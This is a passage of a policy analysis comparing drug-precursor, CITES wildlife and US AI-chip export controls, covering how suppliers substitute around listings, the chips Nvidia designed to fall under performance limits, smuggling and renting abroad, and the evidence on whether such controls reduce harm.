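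Guinea has since set up a permit database at the Secretariat's urging. Guinea issued no CITES permits in 2024, so the database hasn't yet had a real test.

The Nigerian permits would probably have gone through electronically too. Chinese customs officials were holding the wood because it had arrived without papers, so a time stamp would have given them no new information. They needed a rule against accepting the late permits.

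Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where chip sellers would upload their customer checks. The platform would compare these with licences and shipping records, then flag large buyers that nobody had checked and reports that listed the wrong site. This would catch missing paperwork and orders that exceeded a licence, but not a shell company with a complete file or the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro allegations.

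BIS could start with the licensed H200 trade, because a dealer in China with smuggled H200s can now show a real licence that covers a different batch. BIS could require the exporter to file every serial number when the US laboratory tests its sample, and attach the list to the licence. The dealer could then no longer use that licence to account for an H200 whose serial number isn't on the list.

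## What happens when trade moves to items outside the list?

If a close substitute isn't on the list, traffickers can buy it without a permit. This is often easier than forging one, and it leaves officials with no permit to check.

INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) counts 147 chemicals in the roughly 500 incidents that governments shared through its incident system in the year to November 2024. Only 18 of them, or 12 per cent, were under international control.

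The INCB's 88 per cent is a share of chemical names, not tonnes, so it doesn't show how much of drug makers' supply is unlisted. Many of the unlisted chemicals are also ordinary industrial ones that weren't designed to get around a list. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) has a better measure for designer precursors. They made up about 90 per cent, by weight, of the key precursors (those that form the core of the drug) that EU authorities seized in 2023. The report gives the total as 142.5 tonnes in its text and 145.3 tonnes in its chart, but the share is about the same with either figure.

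Traffickers replace some listed chemicals much less often. Governments reported seizing 23,695 litres of acetic anhydride in 2023, compared with 17 litres of its best-known unlisted substitute. Heroin makers probably have little reason to switch while they can get acetic anhydride from domestic trade, where the INCB says most known diversion now happens.

### Fentanyl and amphetamine precursors

For synthetic drugs, traffickers have switched again and again. The table gives the year or month in which each UN listing took effect.

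| Drug | Listed | Next substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fentanyl | NPP and ANPP, October 2017 | 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl |
| Fentanyl | 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl, November 2022 | 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone |
| Fentanyl | 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone, December 2024 | Another relative of 4-piperidone, already seized in 2023 |
| Amphetamines | APAAN, 2014 | APAA |
| Amphetamines | APAA, 2019 | MAPA |
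| Amphetamines | MAPA, 2020 | BMK glycidic acid and its esters (close variants of the acid) |
| Amphetamines | BMK glycidic acid and eight esters, December 2024 | None seen by November 2024 |

Traffickers switch chemicals faster than the UN lists them. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted for the latest listings on 19 March 2024, and they took effect 259 days later. An EU listing can easily take a year, and the European Commission says traffickers need less time than that to come up with a new substance. They also switch before the law changes, as when they moved from APAA to MAPA because they expected governments to list APAA.

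Listing doesn't always end a chemical's use, though. In 2023, six years after ANPP was listed, governments still seized more of it than of any other listed fentanyl precursor. They seized more than 580 kilograms that year, while exporters gave notice of only 2 grams of legal trade the following year.

EU seizures give a rough idea of how long a listing delays traffickers. The EU listed APAAN at the end of 2013, and APAA, MAPA and two BMK glycidic substances in 2020. The table shows selected years, including the low point after each listing.

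| Year | Designer precursors seized (tonnes) | Traditional key precursors seized (tonnes) | Designer share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 59% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
| 2020 | 36.1 | 6.5 | 85% |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

Seizures of designer precursors stayed below their 2013 level for four years after the first listing. After the 2020 listing, they rose back above the earlier level within two years. These figures are only rough estimates of the delay because they include ecstasy precursors, depend on police effort and can jump with one large haul. The pandemic may also explain part of the 2021 dip.

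The two BMK glycidic substances did not become scarce after the EU listed them in 2020. According to the Commission, this was because they were not yet listed internationally, so suppliers elsewhere could keep making them. In 2023, eight governments reported seizing nearly 56 tonnes of this group, including 16 tonnes in Hungary.

### Listing a whole family

Governments can cover the next substitute in advance by listing a family of related chemicals at once, which regulators call group scheduling. Canada, which already controlled 4-piperidone and its salts, has extended the listing to the chemical's derivatives and analogues. The extended listing covers 1-boc-4-piperidone and should also cover the third relative, which the UN tables still omit.

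China did something similar in September 2024 when it listed BMK glycidic acid with all of its esters, whereas the UN list names eight. It did the same for a related group of ecstasy precursors. Chinese rules now cover production, purchase and transport of these chemicals as well as trade across the border. China's listing matters more than most national listings because all BMK glycidic shipments reported in 2024 with a known origin came from mainland China or Hong Kong.

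The UN has moved partway toward listing chemicals before traffickers are known to use them. Most of the esters it listed in 2024 had never turned up in a seizure, so they didn't meet the convention's usual requirement for evidence of use in drug manufacture. Every member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs still voted to list them.

The early results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. The INCB noted that no new amphetamine substitute had come to its attention, whereas new ones had appeared after earlier listings. But its data end on 1 November 2024, two months after China's controls began and a month before the UN's did.

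Governments have longer experience with listing finished drugs as a class. The United States did this for fentanyl-related drugs in 2018, and China followed in 2019. According to US Justice Department testimony cited by the European Commission, the American measure greatly slowed the appearance of new fentanyl-related drugs. But suppliers can also switch to drugs outside the class. Nitazenes, a chemically different group of opioids, have since spread, and the INCB has added their precursors to its watch list.

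Drug makers can also make the listed precursor themselves from common chemicals. Large laboratories in Mexico already do this for methamphetamine. Governments can't ban those chemicals, because ordinary industry uses them.

A broad family may also include chemicals that researchers need. The EU impact assessment considered two versions, both of which would generally ban the chemicals. The first would cover 110 to 200 designer precursors, and laboratories would only have to notify officials of small amounts for legitimate use. The second, stricter version would cover 300 to 400 and require a special licence every time.

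Naming chemicals individually has costs too. The Commission assumes that each of about 1,200 licensed companies spends an hour and a half checking whether it handles a newly listed substance, at €35.65 an hour. For the 30 or so additions it expects under current rules, this comes to:

1,200 × 1.5 × €35.65 × 30 ≈ €1.9 million

That is small for an industry of this size, and a family listing wouldn't remove the need to check. The stronger argument for listing families is that traffickers would find it harder to switch to a related chemical that isn't listed. Customs officers would still struggle to recognise new designer precursors, because these often have no standard name or CAS number, and a handheld scanner can identify only substances whose chemical signature is in its library.

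The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would create a separate category for designer precursors. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described it as a proposal in June. Meanwhile, the EU continues to list substances by name. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), assessed nine more precursors in 2025, and controls on them began on 18 September 2026.

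### Rosewood, eels and the rush before a ban

Timber traders can't create a new species, but they can often sell another one to the same customers. China's national standard for *hongmu*, the dark red wood used in traditional furniture, originally recognised 33 species. A buyer who couldn't get one of them could choose another that still counted as hongmu.

After CITES listed Siamese rosewood in 2013, traders bought more of other Asian rosewoods and of a West African species, the one in the Nigerian and Guinean permit cases. CITES added the West African species to Appendix II in January 2017. Demand also grew for mukula, a related species from Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and CITES listed it in 2019. In 2023, CITES extended the controls to all African populations of their genus.

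The listings were not the only cause of these shifts. Loggers had already cut most of the large Siamese rosewood trees, so traders would have needed other sources anyway.

CITES had already tried a family listing in 2017, when it required permits for trade in the whole *Dalbergia* genus, around 300 species of rosewood and related trees. Officers no longer had to tell one *Dalbergia* species from another. But guitar and clarinet makers use the same wood, so musicians and manufacturers needed papers for finished instruments until CITES members exempted the instruments in 2019.

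Demand for eels moved to another species after the EU stopped exporting European eels in 2010. Asian eel farms looked for young eels elsewhere, and the price Maine fishermen received for young American eels rose about tenfold between 2010 and 2012. Poor catches in Asia and the 2011 Japanese tsunami probably also contributed to the increase. In late 2025, CITES members voted down a proposal to list the remaining freshwater eels, so trade can still move to unlisted species.

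Traders may also rush to buy a species before a ban starts. Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues warned that last-minute bans can increase trade (*Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, 2007). CITES took 240 to 420 days to put a ban in place, and trade tended to rise in the meantime, according to Philstar's *PSC, tali ang kamay* (2007). This trade was legal, so better policing of smugglers wouldn't have stopped it. Rivalan and colleagues called for faster listing and closer control of permits and quotas during the transition.

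Susan Mainka, a conservation official, objected that a long series of elephant proposals since 1989 had not set off similar rises in illegal trade (ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*). Her example shows that a rush isn't inevitable, but it concerns illegal trade, while Rivalan's main finding concerns legal trade. A more serious problem is that governments tend to propose bans when trade is already growing, so some of the increase might have happened without the proposal.

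CITES doesn't require anyone to consider these reactions in advance. Challender et al. (2019), in *Inadequacies in establishing CITES trade bans*, point out that supporters of an Appendix I listing have to show the threat to the species but not the likely effects of listing it. The INCB at least has to consider how easily drug makers could switch to other chemicals before it recommends controlling one.

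### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The first US chip controls set a limit on performance instead of naming products. The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if its processing score (the measure BIS now calls TPP) was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

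The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by changing one. Within about a month it was offering China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, which had nearly all the H100's processing power for AI but the same slower links.

Slower links make it harder to use thousands of chips together, so the limit had some effect. But engineers could partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips busy while data moved between them.

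BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link condition and adding performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A limit on TPP alone would have let a designer sell several small, efficient chips in place of one big one. Under the density rule, a weaker chip must also be spread over a lot of silicon, which makes it expensive to produce.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fit the new limits closely. It used the same 814-square-millimetre silicon design as the H100 with most of its processing power disabled:

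TPP: 296 × 8 = 2,368

Density: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Controls began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 was just under both. But its memory was faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text with a trained model, so the H20 was much better for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

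SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Nvidia to ship about a million H20s in 2024. In total processing performance (TPP), that equals about 150,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 159,000 smuggled into China that year. Legal sales of one below-limit chip may therefore have added about as much processing power in China as all smuggling did that year.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, but that summer it agreed to license H20 sales. In its 2026 licensing policy for faster chips, BIS limited TPP to 21,000 and memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second, far more bandwidth than the H20 offers. AMD's MI325X qualifies with a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit to fit an existing chip.

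A performance limit is meant to leave weaker chips on sale, so the sale of a chip below the limit doesn't necessarily mean the control has failed. A designer precursor is different because it makes the same drug as the chemical it replaces. The A800 and H800 showed that the limit was badly set, because they kept most of what Chinese developers wanted. The H20 is harder to judge because it was much weaker for training models but very good for running them.

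### Stockpiles

Chip buyers can rush to beat a ban too. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024, partly because they feared tighter controls. BIS published those controls in October with 30 days' notice, but six days later it told Nvidia that they applied to its products immediately.

That shortened the formal warning, but companies could still guess what was coming. In the first three months of 2025, they reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion.

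Makers of designer precursors have less need to stockpile if they already have another related chemical ready. Stockpiling is valuable to chip buyers because chips last for years.

### Rented and Chinese-made computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also get around the limits by renting chips abroad instead of buying them. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is no different from one trained on the same chips in Shenzhen, and the developer can send it home over the internet. Precursors have no close equivalent, although a drug maker can move its laboratory to a country where the chemicals are easier to get and ship the drug from there.

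In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Indonesia. The arrangement required no smuggling. At roughly 2.5 H100s per chip, the total is about 5,750 H100-equivalents, more than seven times the limit of about 760 in the new rule on remote access. A seller would now need a licence to supply chips for such a deal if it knew about the customer.

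Smaller deals are harder to control because the limit applies to each data centre. If BIS doesn't add up the chips at different sites, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres and stay below the limit. Splitting the work across sites would slow training but matter less for running finished models, because each site can serve its own users.

Chinese-made chips are further outside the system, since a Chinese company can buy a Huawei chip at home without a US licence or foreign middleman. BIS has instead tried to restrict what Huawei and its suppliers need, including chipmaking equipment, advanced memory and access to foreign factories. In May 2025 it also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, including three named models, anywhere in the world could break US rules, but Beijing has no reason to enforce that warning.

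The scale of this substitution is disputed. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, which have about 80 per cent of an H100's TPP, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling that year. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at about 800,000 chips, which would make domestic production a larger source than smuggling.

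Some of these chips weren't fully domestic. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of the chips) for Huawei through front companies. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that foundries must presume an advanced processor needs a licence unless, for example, an approved designer ordered it or an approved packaging firm confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This is a stronger version of group scheduling, because BIS doesn't have to predict the next design.

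### A performance limit or a list of names?

BIS uses both lists of named products and performance limits. If nobody updates them, a list gets weaker because suppliers bring out products that aren't on it, while a performance limit gets stricter because ordinary products improve until they exceed it.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had a TPP of about 5,300 and came under the 2023 controls. Nvidia then released the 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. BIS can't ignore gaming cards, because many of them together can do useful AI work, even though few people would think of one as a frontier AI chip.

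| Kind of rule | What it catches | What it misses | How it becomes outdated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of names | The exact chemical, species or chip | Close substitutes | As soon as a new substitute appears |
| Family listing | Close relatives, including ones nobody has seen yet | Other families, and common chemicals used to make a listed one | When suppliers find another route |
| Performance limit | Any chip above the limit, whatever its name | Chips just below it, strengths it doesn't measure, and many weak chips used together | As ordinary chips improve, or users come to need a different strength |

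A limit on several measures is harder to design around than a limit on one. It still needs regular review, because developers may come to value something that BIS doesn't measure, as they did with the H20's memory.

### Who can make a substitute?

Designing a competitive AI chip from scratch takes years, hundreds of millions of dollars and access to one of very few advanced factories, while a chemist can alter a precursor with much less. European police and forensic chemists told the Commission that makers of designer precursors face hardly any limits on what they can invent.

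Nvidia still produced the A800 faster than most traffickers could have brought a new chemical to market, because it only had to slow down a chip it already made. Substitution can therefore be fast even when there are few possible suppliers, but having few suppliers makes it easy to see. Nvidia sells its chips openly and gives customers their specifications, so BIS can compare a new chip with the limits before many have shipped. Drug authorities, by contrast, usually learn of a new precursor when somebody seizes it.

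BIS hasn't always used this advantage. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to stay just under the limit and still enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". The H20's specifications had already leaked by then, but BIS didn't require a licence for it until sixteen months later.

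## Does tighter control reduce the harm it targets?

Suppliers and buyers usually find a substitute or another route eventually, but a control can reduce harm until they do. The best evidence on how much and for how long concerns methamphetamine. American hospitals, police and treatment clinics kept detailed records through several crackdowns on its precursors, so researchers can look for changes in drug use itself.

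### Closing two suppliers

In May 1995 US authorities shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half the precursors for methamphetamine nationally. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared records from before and after the shutdown, mainly in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, admissions to drug treatment by 35 per cent and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions for cocaine and heroin didn't change, so a general shift in hospital practice is unlikely to explain the fall in amphetamine admissions.

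The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime never fell much.

Even a temporary drop can be worth having. If hospital admissions halve and then climb steadily back to normal over 18 months, they average 25 per cent below normal over that period, so the drop prevents about four and a half months' worth of admissions. The recovery doesn't undo that benefit, because people don't later take the drugs they missed.

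### Which precursor controls worked?

In the fullest review of this evidence, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray collected 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of them effective. These were both supplier closures, 5 of the 10 rules on wholesale trade, and 7 of the 25 rules on retail sales. A 2011 review by Rebecca McKetin and colleagues covered only methamphetamine rules and found evidence only from North America.

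The count of 14 probably includes one event twice. James Cunningham, a public health researcher who led at least 11 of the 26 studies, examined a federal law that tightened controls on ephedrine products in 1995. His team linked the law to a 68-point fall in purity and a 48 per cent fall in Californian hospital admissions. Dobkin and Nicosia linked almost identical falls to the closures a few months earlier, so nobody can say how much the law added.

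The table shows how long the larger effects lasted, according to the studies in the review.

| Intervention | Main effects | How long they lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 US law on wholesale records: heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| The same law: cocaine | Price up 36% | 1 to 2 years |
| 1995 US closures: methamphetamine | Purity down 70 points, hospital admissions down 50% | 4 months for price, up to 18 months for the rest |
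| 2006 US rule on sodium permanganate: cocaine | Price up 100%, use in the past year down 32% | Little recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| 2007 closure of a Mexican company: methamphetamine | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56%, US use in the past year down 35% | Until 2008 for admissions; use still lower in 2014 |

Closing a supplier has a large effect when traffickers depend on it. Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine is a complex industrial process, so few factories do it, and one corrupt company can supply much of the illegal market. Once it closes, traffickers look for another supplier or another recipe. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine recovers fastest because its makers can easily change ingredients and move their laboratories, whereas heroin and cocaine production is harder to relocate.

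The longest-lasting results are the hardest to believe. A US rule on sodium permanganate, a substitute for the chemical that cocaine makers normally use, supposedly doubled the American price of cocaine and cut use by about a third for years. But Colombia began seizing much more cocaine around the same time, which could explain some of the shortage. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test, which is to check for the same disruption in other countries' markets. It should appear there because their cocaine also comes from South America.

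The Mexican result needs similar caution. According to the US Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007 and fell significantly over the next two years, while purity rose. If the drug was cheap and strong again by 2009, the closure probably wasn't the main reason fewer people reported using it in 2014.

None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, and the most recent intervention dates from 2010, before most of the switch to designer precursors. The same controls could work less well now.

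### Cold medicine and small laboratories

Limits on retail sales were the most common intervention and had the weakest effect on drug use. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Shops had to keep the medicines out of customers' reach and limit how much each person bought, and most had to check identification.

US states adopted laws controlling methamphetamine precursors at different times, which allows a better comparison than a single national crackdown would. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Production within the states fell less, by about 25 per cent, because most of the lost laboratories were small.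 But the price didn't rise, and neither workplace drug tests nor hospital tests showed a drop in use.

Imports from Mexico replaced the lost domestic supply. Freylejer and Orr, whose 2023 study is in the review, estimated that the state laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Mexico's share of supply then rose from around 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent near the border, which spared buyers 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase they would otherwise have faced.

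Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. The economists Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories but no effect on the price of methamphetamine. In the Czech Republic, small producers had dominated the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found that arrests and poisonings did not fall after retail rules were tightened there, and that organised crime took a larger role.

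Whether the American laws succeeded depends on the harm they were meant to reduce. They closed a third of home laboratories, which helped the people living nearby because these laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste, but they failed to reduce methamphetamine use.

### Do listed species recover?

CITES can take decades to show results. Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2023), in *International environmental agreements and imperfect enforcement*, combined counts of wild vertebrate populations from 1950 to 2015 with the dates CITES listed each species. Their data cover more than 3,000 species in 185 countries, including 569 that CITES listed at some point. They followed each population over time instead of simply comparing listed species with unlisted ones, because governments tend to list species that are already in trouble.

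In countries with strong enforcement, populations of CITES-listed species were about 22 per cent larger 16 to 20 years after listing, and about 66 per cent larger after more than 20 years. In countries with weak enforcement, only large animals such as elephants and rhinos benefited. A ban on commercial trade (Appendix I) did no better than the permit system (Appendix II).

Heid and Márquez-Ramos measured enforcement by whether a country's laws meet four CITES requirements, such as penalties for illegal trade. A country can pass such laws and still have corrupt permit officers. Listed species also tend to get other help, such as new parks or hunting limits. The study accounts for national conditions such as habitat loss and corruption, but it can't fully separate the effect of a listing from that of a recovery programme for the same species. The 66 per cent figure therefore probably overstates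 what trade controls achieve alone.

A species in decline may wait more than 25 years to benefit from a CITES listing. CITES takes more than ten years on average to list a species after scientists have identified trade as a threat to it, and it then takes 16 years or more for populations to clearly grow.

Trade itself responds more strongly. *CITES and the Zoonotic Disease Content in International Wildlife Trade* estimates that moving a species from Appendix II to Appendix I cuts the number of animals traded by 58 per cent. A fall in recorded trade doesn't mean that fewer animals leave the wild, because some trade may have continued illegally. *Wildlife and Conflict* provides some evidence that restrictions reduce supply, finding that Chinese wholesale prices for wildlife rose by about one standard deviation when CITES restrictions took effect. But higher prices also make poaching more profitable.

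Wildlife trade restrictions have had mixed results in southern Africa. *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures on conservation* (Hiller and ’t Sas-Rolfes, 2024) found 46 studies of trade restrictions, only six of which dealt with the effect of CITES trade bans on conservation. The 1989 ivory ban reduced elephant poaching for some years, but poaching persisted where governments were corrupt, civil unrest was widespread or ivory markets were unregulated. When CITES set a zero quota for Asian pangolins in 2000, the trade appears to have moved to illegal markets.

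### The 2008 ivory sale

CITES relaxed the ivory ban in 2008, and researchers still disagree about the result. In July it approved a one-time sale of government stockpiles from four African countries to China, which bought 62 tons, and Japan, which bought 45. Supporters hoped that legal ivory would lower prices and put poachers out of business.

Economic theory predicts only part of that benefit. Let *s* be how much poachers' supply falls when the price drops by a dollar, and *d* how much buyers' demand rises. Legal sales then displace this share of their own volume:

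Share displaced = s ÷ (s + d)

If *s* and *d* are equal, 100 tons of legal ivory displace 50 tons of poached ivory. But a legal sale can also make ivory more socially acceptable and help smugglers pass off their stock as legal. If either effect is large enough, poaching rises.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, concluded that a legal ivory sale approved by CITES increased poaching. CITES had set up 79 monitoring sites in Africa and Asia, where field staff record how many of the dead elephants they find were killed by poachers. The poached share rose by about 66 per cent when CITES announced the sale, and ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by an estimated 71 per cent.

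The technical advisers to the CITES monitoring programme rejected this in CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They said poaching rose from 2006, dipped in 2009 and peaked in 2011, with no jump in 2008. Much of the dispute is about how to average the poached share of dead elephants across sites. Suppose poachers killed 60 of the 200 dead elephants at one site and all 4 at another. A simple average of the two shares, 30 and 100 per cent, is 65 per cent. Counting every carcass equally gives 64 out of 204, or 31 per cent.

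The advisers want to give more weight to sites with more carcasses, because a percentage based on four elephants is unreliable. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, reply that pooling the carcasses gives a number with no useful meaning, since the number found at each site depends on how many elephants live there and how hard staff search. They add that the advisers' weighting, done correctly, gives virtually the same jump.

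The advisers suggested other causes, and Hsiang and Sekar had good answers to several. Shipping costs fell in 2009, a year too late to explain the jump. Chinese sales of gold, diamonds and jewellery showed no similar jump. In 2007, CITES agreed to pause further ivory sales, but that was a year too early. Ruling out a few alternatives doesn't establish that the sale was responsible, though, and Hsiang and Sekar say it wasn't the only cause.

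The size of the jump remains uncertain, but neither side found the lasting fall in poaching that supporters had predicted. This is a reason to be cautious about BIS's licensed H200 sales to China, which could displace some smuggling but also help dealers pass off smuggled chips as legal. Stigma matters less for chips, because Chinese buyers do not seem embarrassed to own them.

### What would success look like for chips?

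Nobody has published a study of the chip controls as rigorous as the one on cold medicines. The rules applied to all of China at once, so there is no uncontrolled province to compare with. Analysts have to judge the controls by how many chips China has, what it pays for them and how far behind it is.

China probably has fewer AI chips than it would have had without export controls. ChinaTalk estimates that it has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, which is about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million that the leading designers have supplied worldwide. Before the October 2023 rules, China and other restricted destinations accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue. At that share, China would have 4 to 5 million, so the controls may have cut its computing power by 30 to 44 per cent. The comparison is crude, partly because Chinese companies were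 stockpiling in 2023, but it suggests that the controls have had a large effect despite smuggling.

Prices also suggest that the controls have an effect. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer paying that much gets only half to two thirds as many chips for the same money. The premium goes to the smuggler, and on a server with eight chips at $30,000 each it comes to between $120,000 and $240,000.

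A falling premium could mean that smuggling has become easier, or that buyers no longer need smugglers because they can rent chips or buy Huawei's. BIS could tell which only by tracking the number of chips as well as the price.

The closest thing to an experiment came in April 2025, when the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 for about three months. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips reached China in that time. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in roughly the same period, so by value the smuggled chips replaced about an eighth of the blocked ones.

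The smuggled chips may have replaced a much larger share of the blocked H20s in computing power than in dollars. At about $12,000 each, $8 billion buys some 670,000 H20s, equal to 100,000 H100s by TPP. If the smuggled chips were all B200s at $60,000 each, $1 billion bought about 17,000 of them, equal to roughly 40,000 H100s. Some of that smuggling would have happened without the block, and the reporters can't have found all of it. Still, the block seems to have deprived China of more computing power than smugglers brought in.

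### Do the controls slow China or help its chip industry?

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. These accounts show that the controls hurt at least one leading company, but they don't show how many months the controls set Chinese AI back. DeepSeek also built its V3 model on a fairly small number of weakened chips, so better software has made up for some of the shortage.

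Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, as the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has a commercial interest, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has a good reason to put up with Huawei's weaker software, and its orders pay for Huawei's next chip.

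However, Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. In 2026 it also refused to admit most of the H200s that Washington had approved, which suggests that looser controls wouldn't now bring the old market back. Huang could reply that the controls made Beijing so determined.

Extra demand alone doesn't enable Chinese companies to make more chips. The United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment, and many of Huawei's early Ascend chips contained silicon that front companies had obtained from TSMC. If Huawei makes closer to 200,000 chips a year than 800,000, the extra demand exceeds what Chinese factories can supply.

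The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far, while giving Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Whether the benefit to those chipmakers eventually outweighs the slowdown depends largely on export controls on chipmaking equipment.

### What is a delay worth?

Chips last for years, so a delayed chip can still be used later, whereas delaying a dose of methamphetamine often permanently prevents its use. But the delayed chip will compete with newer ones, so the buyer loses the chip's most valuable year.

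Suppose a chip is useful for five years and loses 30 per cent of its value each year as better ones appear. If its first year is worth 1, the five years are worth:

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 ≈ 2.77

A buyer who receives the chip a year late and retires it on the original date loses 36 per cent of the chip's value (1 ÷ 2.77), but only 20 per cent of its working life. The loss is smaller if the buyer can spend the money on a newer chip instead. BIS's fixed performance limit prevents a Chinese company from doing that legally, but a smuggler can offer the latest model.

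Delaying chip purchases reduces a country's total computing power only while the delay continues. If China's computing power would otherwise double every year, a control that keeps it a year behind halves what it has at any given time. If the control delays one year's purchases and then stops working, the gap closes once the late chips arrive. A one-off crackdown on a large smuggling ring may therefore do less lasting good than a control that causes a smaller delay but that BIS can maintain.

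The benefit also depends on what other countries do with the time. If the United States uses a year's lead to fix weaknesses in its computer networks, it will be better protected even after China catches up. Most of the benefit ends when the delay ends if the government does nothing with the year.

### Costs to legal users

Controls on cold medicines inconvenience buyers slightly, with a queue, an identity check and sometimes a doctor's appointment. They did more harm by leading manufacturers to replace pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine in many products to keep them on open shelves. This became clear only years later, in 2023, when an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration unanimously concluded that phenylephrine doesn't relieve a blocked nose when taken by mouth. Millions of people with colds had therefore been buying a decongestant that didn't work, partly because of rules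 that did not measurably reduce methamphetamine use.

The burden of wildlife controls often falls on much poorer people. One study that Hiller and ’t Sas-Rolfes reviewed estimated that the 1989 ivory ban halved the potential economic contribution of Botswana's elephants over 15 years. When Botswana banned hunting in 2014, villagers lost jobs and income, suffered more crop damage and became more hostile to wildlife. Botswana imposed the hunting ban itself rather than under a CITES rule, but the ban shows how a restriction can weaken local support for the animals it protects. Crocodiles and vicuñas (wild relatives of the llama) did better. In both cases, CITES combined strict limits with helping countries set up a sustainable legal trade.

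The most visible cost of chip controls is to the seller. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, on top of the lost sales. Chinese universities and hospitals with no military connection also pay more for chips or go without them.

Honest buyers in countries such as Malaysia lose money while they wait for a licence. By the calculation above, a chip loses about 9 per cent of its lifetime value if a licence takes three months. For an order of 100 eight-chip servers, which contain about $24 million of chips, the loss is roughly $2 million. BIS could therefore save honest buyers far more by deciding quickly than by shortening the application.

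## What makes governments and companies comply?

Enforcing controls costs governments and companies money and often brings them little benefit. A small health ministry has more urgent work than filling in form D, and a chip reseller earns nothing on an order it refuses. Whether they comply depends largely on what they would lose by not complying.

### What the INCB can do to a government

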